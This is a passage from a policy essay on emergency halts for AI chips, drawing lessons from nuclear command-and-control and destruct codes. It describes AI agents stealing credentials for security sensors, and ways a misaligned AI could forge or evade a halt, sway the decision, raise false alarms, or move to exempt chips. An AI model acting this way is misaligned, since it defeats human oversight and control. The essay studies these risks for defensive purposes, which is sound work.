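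They found the parallel weak in two respects. A ballistic missile has a "return address", but a defender may never learn who launched a cyberattack. A cyberattack also usually does less damage than a nuclear war, and the damage is often reversible, so leaders have less reason to accept the risks of pre-delegation. In many cases leaders may not need to pre-delegate, because system administrators already have the authority to block attacks on their own networks.

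In 2008, for example, malicious code got into the networks of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. The Pentagon could not establish exactly who was responsible, but it could still respond by banning flash drives, which had carried the code, throughout the military.

Feaver and Geers also argued that cyberattacks usually proceed at human speed, with many steps at which a defender can intervene. The 2026 attack made their point about speed outdated, since no human team could easily sustain 160 actions an hour for days. But the agents still took many steps, and OpenAI missed several chances to intervene.

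Their distinction between blocking an attack and striking back is more useful for AI halts than the nuclear comparison. They would allow simple defensive blocking even when the attacker is unknown, but would require clear attribution before any significant retaliation. A company that pauses its own chips is like an administrator protecting a network, and its staff should be free to act on suspicion. Stopping someone else's chips, as a government officer might, is closer to a counterstrike, even if the purpose is defensive. The officer should need good evidence that the dangerous AI is running on those chips.

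### Stopping without an order

Each British prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the missile submarines, with instructions for a nuclear war in which the government has been lost. Each letter stays in a safe on board, presumably unread. The commander would have to decide whether the government was really gone before opening it. The arrangement works because a British submarine crew can fire without a code from London, so this is another case where no lock restrains the delegate.

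The Soviet Union went further in the 1980s and built Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand". Feaver and Geers say it provided for a nuclear response if it detected physical signs of a nuclear strike. Other accounts describe a less automatic system, which leaders would switch on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the high command had failed, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that broadcast the firing order to the surviving missiles.

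OpenAI is developing an automatic stop that, like Perimeter, relies on an alarm followed by silence. If a monitor raises an alarm during a test and the staff it pages do not respond within a short time, the system will end the test. A mistaken stop would interrupt a test, a far smaller harm than the millions of deaths a mistake by Perimeter could have caused.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI jobs a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in every thousand. Stopping a job after every alarm would cause ten mistaken stops a day. If staff answer 95 percent of the alarms in time, and the system stops only the jobs whose alarms go unanswered, mistaken stops fall to one every two days. In a real emergency, the system would still stop the job if nobody answered the alarm, but not if someone answered and wrongly dismissed it, which is roughly what happened on June 27. For the most serious alarms, it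 would be safer to stop the job first and alert staff afterwards.

Ten mistaken stops a day might be tolerable if each one halted a single job, but not if each one shut down every AI chip in a country. Automatic halts should therefore be small, and people should decide whether to widen them.

An automatic halt also depends on a monitor that the AI cannot switch off. On July 19, agents at OpenAI obtained credentials for the security tool's sensors, though the company does not report that the agents used those credentials to disable anything. One remedy is to stop the job if the monitor either raises an alarm or stops reporting. An ordinary fault would then stop legitimate work, as with chip licenses.

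### Pledges of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already promised in its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. Someone might take these statements as a reason to require a human decision before any AI halt.

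The statement by Biden and Xi concerns the use of nuclear weapons, so it gives no such reason. The 1983 alarm shows why a person should decide whether to use them. A system that launched whenever satellites reported an attack would have started a war because of sunlight on clouds. If a similar false alarm triggers an automatic halt, people can check the evidence and restart the chips.

The American promise is a harder case because it also covers ending nuclear use, which is a kind of halt. But a country that stops firing during a nuclear war may expose itself to further attack or appear to surrender, so a machine that made that choice wrongly could do irreversible harm. Pausing a suspicious AI test for an hour carries no comparable risk.

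Keeping humans in control is a reason to allow small automatic stops. When an AI works faster than its operators can follow, they have already lost control of some decisions, and a pause gives them time to regain it. Human control is also a reason not to let a machine restart the chips, since that could let a dangerous AI continue. It is also a reason not to automatically halt chips that hospitals or missile-warning systems depend on, because some of the harm could be permanent.

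## What happens when an order is wrong, forged or abused

A group of AI chips stopped by an honest mistake can be restarted. But a government that creates a stop command also has to worry that someone else might send it. American nuclear planners, for example, considered giving missiles a command that would destroy them in flight, but they never installed one, mainly because they feared that an enemy would obtain the codes.

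### A command to destroy missiles in flight

Test missiles usually carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if the missile goes off course. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, Frankel (1990) proposed a similar device for nuclear-armed missiles and called it a "destructive action link", by analogy with the PAL.

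In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that after an accident or unauthorized launch, the weapon's owner would make every effort to destroy it or make it harmless. Frankel pointed out that the United States had no way to do this once a missile was in flight. He searched military and contractors' archives and found no official study of the idea.

His system would work in five steps:

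1. Satellites, radars or sensors near the silo detect the launch and alert a control center.
2. The people entitled to order a launch decide whether this one was authorized.
3. If it was not, the center sends a destruct code to the missile through satellites.
4. A receiver on the missile compares the code with a stored copy and, if they match, triggers the destruction.
5. The government tells the target country where to look, so that it can confirm that the missile is gone.

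The code would be a random 32-bit number, which allows about four billion possibilities. The receiver would accept only a few attempts. Even with 100 guesses, an enemy would have about one chance in 43 million of destroying a given missile.

It is harder to convince the target country that the missile is no longer a threat. The cheapest method would be to disarm the warhead by radio, but the target country would still see a missile coming and might retaliate. If the warhead were destroyed in an ordinary explosion, the country might suspect that the explosion was staged. Frankel therefore considered setting off the warhead at very low power, far above the Earth, where the target country's satellites could detect the x-rays.

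### How a stop command can disarm its owner

General Thomas Power, who led Strategic Air Command, objected that a self-destruct mechanism would let people with inside knowledge "dud" the weapons (Allen and Levin, 2024, *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*). The receiver on a missile checks only the code, so an enemy who had the right one could attack first and then destroy the American response in flight. A stolen list of codes might be enough to do this, whereas without a destruct command the enemy would have to find and hit each missile.

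An enemy that wrongly believed it had the destruct codes might also be tempted to attack. In terms of the always/never dilemma, a destruct command makes unauthorized use less likely but gives an enemy a new way to stop authorized use.

Frankel thought good design could deal with espionage. The military would change the codes regularly and store them in several places, so no single theft would expose most of the force. It could also split each code between centers. His last safeguard was a "disable code", which would permanently turn off a missile's destruct receiver once leaders had irrevocably decided on war. Senior commanders would keep this code even if they delegated launch authority, so a rogue subordinate could not use it to protect an unauthorized launch.

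This answer suits a deliberate war, but it doesn't cover a launch ordered on warning alone. Frankel would leave the receiver on then, because the warning might be false and the president might want to destroy the missiles. But if the attack was real, an enemy with the codes could also destroy the missiles. The conflict therefore remains when a recall would be most useful.

Karas (2001), in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, also objected that the equipment would be expensive and would give commanders only a few more minutes to decide. Karas added that the other side might detect the launch and fire its own missiles before learning that the first ones had been destroyed. Frankel was more optimistic and estimated that leaders would gain about 20 minutes. He conceded that a president might use the extra time to "play chicken" by launching missiles as a threat, but thought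 this unlikely.

Interest in destruct devices has persisted. The RAND Corporation studied them as one of ten ways to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war, and Mosher's *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (2004) suggested deploying such a system by 2010. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) later urged the government to reexamine them in a wider "failsafe review". Congress ordered an independent review in 2022 and received a briefing on it in 2024, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*.

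In September 2024, Allen and Levin renewed the case for being able to recall a missile after launch. They argue that officials have badly underestimated modern encryption, which could secure a one-way radio link to the missile. The military could load the codes just before launch, leaving a spy little time to steal them. Allen and Levin want the link on Sentinel, the missile that will replace Minuteman.

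### The halt power as a target

An off signal for AI chips has the same weakness, because a country that relies on AI for its industry and defense gives attackers a valuable target when it creates a way to stop its chips. A hostile government could forge a halt just before an attack, and a criminal could threaten to send one unless paid a ransom.

Sastry and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI might also turn remote disablement against computing infrastructure. They conclude that such controls may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and only in particular cases where speed matters. An AI would have a good reason to forge a halt order if the systems monitoring it also ran on accelerators. Hugging Face relied on AI to detect and investigate the July attack, so halting the wrong chips could have left its defenders unable to do either. Monitoring systems should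 therefore run on separate chips with a separate off signal.

A chip's receiver might also have to resist forged signals for years, whereas Frankel's missile receiver would have to resist them for about half an hour of flight. A forged halt does much less permanent damage, though, because the chips survive it.

Copying Frankel's disable code would be risky because no other code would be more useful to an AI trying to keep running. A government at war might still want to turn off the halt mechanism so that an enemy could not use it. If military chips need such an override, it should cover only those chips and expire after a few days.

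The authority could use different keys for different batches of chips, as Petrie suggested, and keep each key in a device that signs at most a few halts an hour unless additional people approve. This limit would hold against someone who had broken into the office network, but not against someone who had extracted the keys from the device.

Engineers face a similar choice when designing the chip's circuitry. Ansari notes that they could put all the enforcement in one processor inside a protective enclosure, which would be easier to guard than thousands of scattered blocks. However, the whole chip would then depend on that processor.

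None of this prevents abuse by the rightful owner of the keys. Sastry and colleagues fear that companies may try to use the government's power for their own ends, and they note that centralized control has often helped governments suppress dissent. If an official ordered a halt to the data center that hosted an opposition newspaper, every signature on the order would be valid. Only limits on what an order can do, and a review by someone else, would help.

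### Nvidia's objection

MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its AI chips. Nvidia replied in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switch and that adding one would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It argued that good security uses several layers of protection so that no single flaw can shut down a system, and that a kill switch would create such a flaw.

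Nvidia compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way for the government to decrypt users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the back door undermined users' trust. Nvidia rejected a comparison with the feature that lets people erase a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls that feature.

The argument about a single point of failure is the strongest, since everything depends on the signing keys. The Clipper comparison is weaker because that chip threatened the privacy of messages, whereas an off signal reveals nothing. Nvidia's complaint about controls that work without the user's knowledge would not apply to a lock that the manufacturer disclosed and let outsiders test, but its complaint about consent still would apply.

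Nvidia already has a power somewhat similar to an off signal, because it signs the firmware for its chips. A thief with its signing key could prepare a harmful update, although owners would have to install it. An off signal would be more dangerous because it would work without any action by the owners.

Supporters of chip security have mostly replied that they don't want a kill switch either. Their main proposal in Congress, the Chip Security Act, is meant to detect smuggling by verifying where advanced chips are. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have allowed inspections, written certifications or signals that check a chip's location. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill expressly states that it should not be read as requiring a kill switch.

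Critics still think the bill could lead to kill switches. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that the bill as proposed would have the Commerce Department study further mechanisms, including kill switches. This is a reasonable concern about later laws, but the study itself would not add a kill switch to any chip.

The dispute has since shifted to tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not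 respond to requests for comment.

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that senators planned to add the bill to the annual defense bill. On November 18, Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) said that negotiations were continuing and that the final text should appear in December. At the end of November, Nvidia was expanding its own chip tracking and restrictions on foreign sales, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026). A halt authority would need tracking to identify which chips to stop, though tracking cannot itself stop them.

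### Leverage over other countries' chips

The Chinese regulator was suspicious of chips that Nvidia said had no kill switch. A law requiring kill switches would give every foreign buyer a much better reason to be suspicious.

Sastry and colleagues suggest that a government could enforce export controls through chip licenses. The same licenses would let the exporting country shut down another country's AI during a trade dispute or a war. The threat alone might be enough to win concessions.

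An off signal with a short time limit gives the exporter less leverage than a license, which the exporter can refuse to renew for as long as it likes. For example, a chip might accept a six-hour halt from the exporting country but reject another one that week unless the importing country also signed it. The exporter could still respond quickly to an escaping AI, but it could not impose a long embargo without the importer's consent.

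Buyers who distrust the lock may switch to chips from other countries. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of "decoupling" among the limits of governing AI through compute. A halt power that a government uses for trade policy could therefore reach fewer chips in a real emergency.

### What a wrongful halt would cost

The CrowdStrike outage is the best measured example of one bad instruction stopping many machines. On July 19, 2024, the security company sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update was genuine, came through the right channel and had passed an automated check. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already crashed about 8.5 million computers.

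Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Staff had to fix many of them by hand, and Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, a firm that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft.

The direct cost of halting AI chips is easy to calculate. The table is based on the illustrative assumptions that a chip rents for $3 an hour and that each dollar of lost computing costs its users another $10 in lost business.

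| Wrongful halt | Lost computing | Losses to users |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips for 6 hours | $180,000 | $1.8 million |
| 10,000 chips for 3 days | $2.2 million | $22 million |
| 1 million chips for 6 hours | $18 million | $180 million |
| 1 million chips for 3 days | $216 million | $2.2 billion |

The losses to users are by far the more uncertain figure. An office computer that costs $1,000 and lasts four years costs about three cents an hour. If the computers in the CrowdStrike outage were down for three days on average, the lost machine time was worth less than $20 million. The losses Parametrix estimated were several hundred times higher. The ratio of user losses to the value of lost machine time could be equally high for chips that do essential work, but close to zero for chips that are training a new model, because the developer loses only some time and the work done since the last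 saved copy.

The harm from a halt depends heavily on what the chips are doing. A halt limited to data centers would not affect Nvidia processors inside equipment such as MRI machines, DNA sequencers and self-driving cars, but it would stop services that run in data centers, such as chatbots, coding agents and some fraud checks. A hospital might not know that its software supplier rents chips in a data center. The halt authority would need a register of such dependencies before an emergency, because nobody could compile one during it.

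### Harm that a restart cannot undo

Restarting the chips ends the outage but does not reverse its effects. A patient whose scan came too late may not recover, and a company may have lost a contract. After the CrowdStrike outage, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, used internet scans to detect disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals they examined. These scans could not measure how many patients were harmed.

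A sudden stop can also leave work half finished. An AI agent might have taken money from one account but not yet paid it into another, or deleted an old database before copying it. Companies can reduce this risk by designing tasks so that a stopped agent either finishes a step or cancels it. They should do this anyway, because ordinary faults can also stop agents.

The outage may also spread after the halt begins. Users who lose one service will turn to its competitors, which may not have enough chips for everyone. When the halted chips restart, all the postponed work will arrive at once, so a six-hour halt could cause disruption for a day or more.

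### An opponent inside the system

Enemies may try to intercept nuclear communications, but a missile can't read the message that orders its destruction or interfere with it. An AI might try to interfere with a halt order if it has goals that the halt would frustrate.

Many companies use AI to write emails, summarize meetings and sort security alerts. An AI that does this work could learn that people were considering a halt. The halt authority should therefore use separate phones and computers, and agree on its procedures in advance so that people have less to discuss during an emergency. The nuclear system similarly uses short messages and sealed codes that the crews already have.

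The AI could also influence the decision. If it supplies the logs or interprets the alarm, it might offer an innocent explanation for its own behavior. It might raise so many false alarms that staff stop paying attention, or provoke a halt of another system. One defense is to require evidence from a source the AI can't alter, as nuclear warning centers do when they check satellite data against radar. A second AI's advice helps less if both models come from the same developer, because they may have the same faults.

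An AI that learns a halt is being discussed may also act sooner. The earlier calculation of whether a halt would arrive in time assumed that the moment of harm was fixed. Slow approval would both delay the halt and give the AI more warning, which is another reason to stop the chips first and hold the discussion afterwards.

Letting chip licenses expire is especially likely to warn an AI of a shutdown, because the chips stop gradually over hours or days. An AI running on many chips would notice the first ones stopping. Cutting the network connections before any chips stop would make this warning less useful to the AI.

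After its outage, CrowdStrike promised to release updates in stages, so that a fault would affect only a few machines at first. A halt authority that tested its order on a few chips would catch some mistakes in the same way, but the test might alert the AI, so staging is better suited to the restart.

Evidence for this danger is still limited, and OpenAI has not reported that its agents used the credentials they stole in July to disable its security tool. But the precautions require little enough effort to be worth taking before anyone knows how serious the danger is.

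### Limits on the halt

Exemptions would protect the services that a sudden stop could harm most. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing and chips that are not for AI. However, a company could evade a halt by mislabeling its chips as exempt, or an AI could evade it by moving to exempt chips.

An inspector could look for exempt chips that use far more power or network capacity than their stated purpose requires. Ansari cites software that correctly identified AI training from such signs 95 percent of the time, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work. An inspector should therefore also visit and count the chips. Rehman criticizes the Chip Security Act for requiring only "periodic" audits, because a company that knows the date can move things beforehand. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at random or on short notice for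 this reason.

If halt orders expire automatically, a wrongful halt ends even if nobody acts to lift it. An official could still prolong the halt by reissuing the order every few hours. An inspector would notice a series of orders that cited no new evidence, and the law could require more signatures for each renewal. If the halt works by withholding licenses, the signing equipment must start issuing them again when the order expires. An inspector can test this on a few chips.

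Once investigators have confirmed that an AI is trying to escape, the halt should instead last until people decide to end it, which requires **a separate set of restart keys**. Frankel wanted different people to handle launching and destroying missiles at any level that could not order a launch itself. Similarly, someone who steals the keys for stopping chips should not be able to restart them, or vice versa. Restarting should also take more signatures after a confirmed emergency than after other halts, since a mistaken restart could let the AI escape.

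Restart keys can fail when nobody has prepared to use them. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a warning of an incoming missile to phones across the state. Officials took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because they had no message ready. An inspector could check for this problem by asking the restart team to bring back a few chips without help from the people who stopped them. The inspector should also check that nobody holds both a stop key and a restart key.

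### Logs, review and drills

A log should record each order, who signed it, what evidence they had, and when the chips stopped and restarted. The people or the AI under investigation may try to alter it, so several organizations should keep copies that the others can't change. Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI doesn't have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors seal containers of nuclear material so that they can tell if someone has opened one.

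Matching copies of a log do not prove that it is true, because they may all contain the same false entry. An inspector should compare the log with the data center's electricity meter, since power use should fall sharply when thousands of chips stop. Other sensors would make deception harder still, because someone would have to fool all of them at once. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* (2003) describes a RAND proposal to monitor missile silos with several kinds of sensor, such as heat, noise and video, and to send the data over both land lines and satellites.

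Reviewers can then use the log as evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act's appeal process would let a company challenge an order, but a decision not to halt would not prompt an appeal. If reviewers examine only the halts, signers will learn that refusing is safer for their careers. Reviewers should therefore also study a sample of dismissed alarms, and judge each decision by what the signers knew at the time. An inspector can check whether the reviewers are independent of the signers, and whether anyone has carried out the reviewers' earlier recommendations.

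Drills test whether the equipment and the people work together. A simulation on a separate network is safe, but it may miss important faults. A better drill sends a real off signal that names only a few chips, then actually restarts them. The false alarm of 1979, which began with a simulated attack, is a reason to use only a few unimportant chips. The inspector should choose the chips and the time, and tell as few people as possible.

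The halt authority may also come to care more about passing drills than about learning from them. In 2014 the Air Force found that about 90 missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about it. Many felt that anything less than a perfect score would damage their careers. Inspectors should be suspicious of perfect results at a halt authority, and staff who report a failed drill should not suffer for it.
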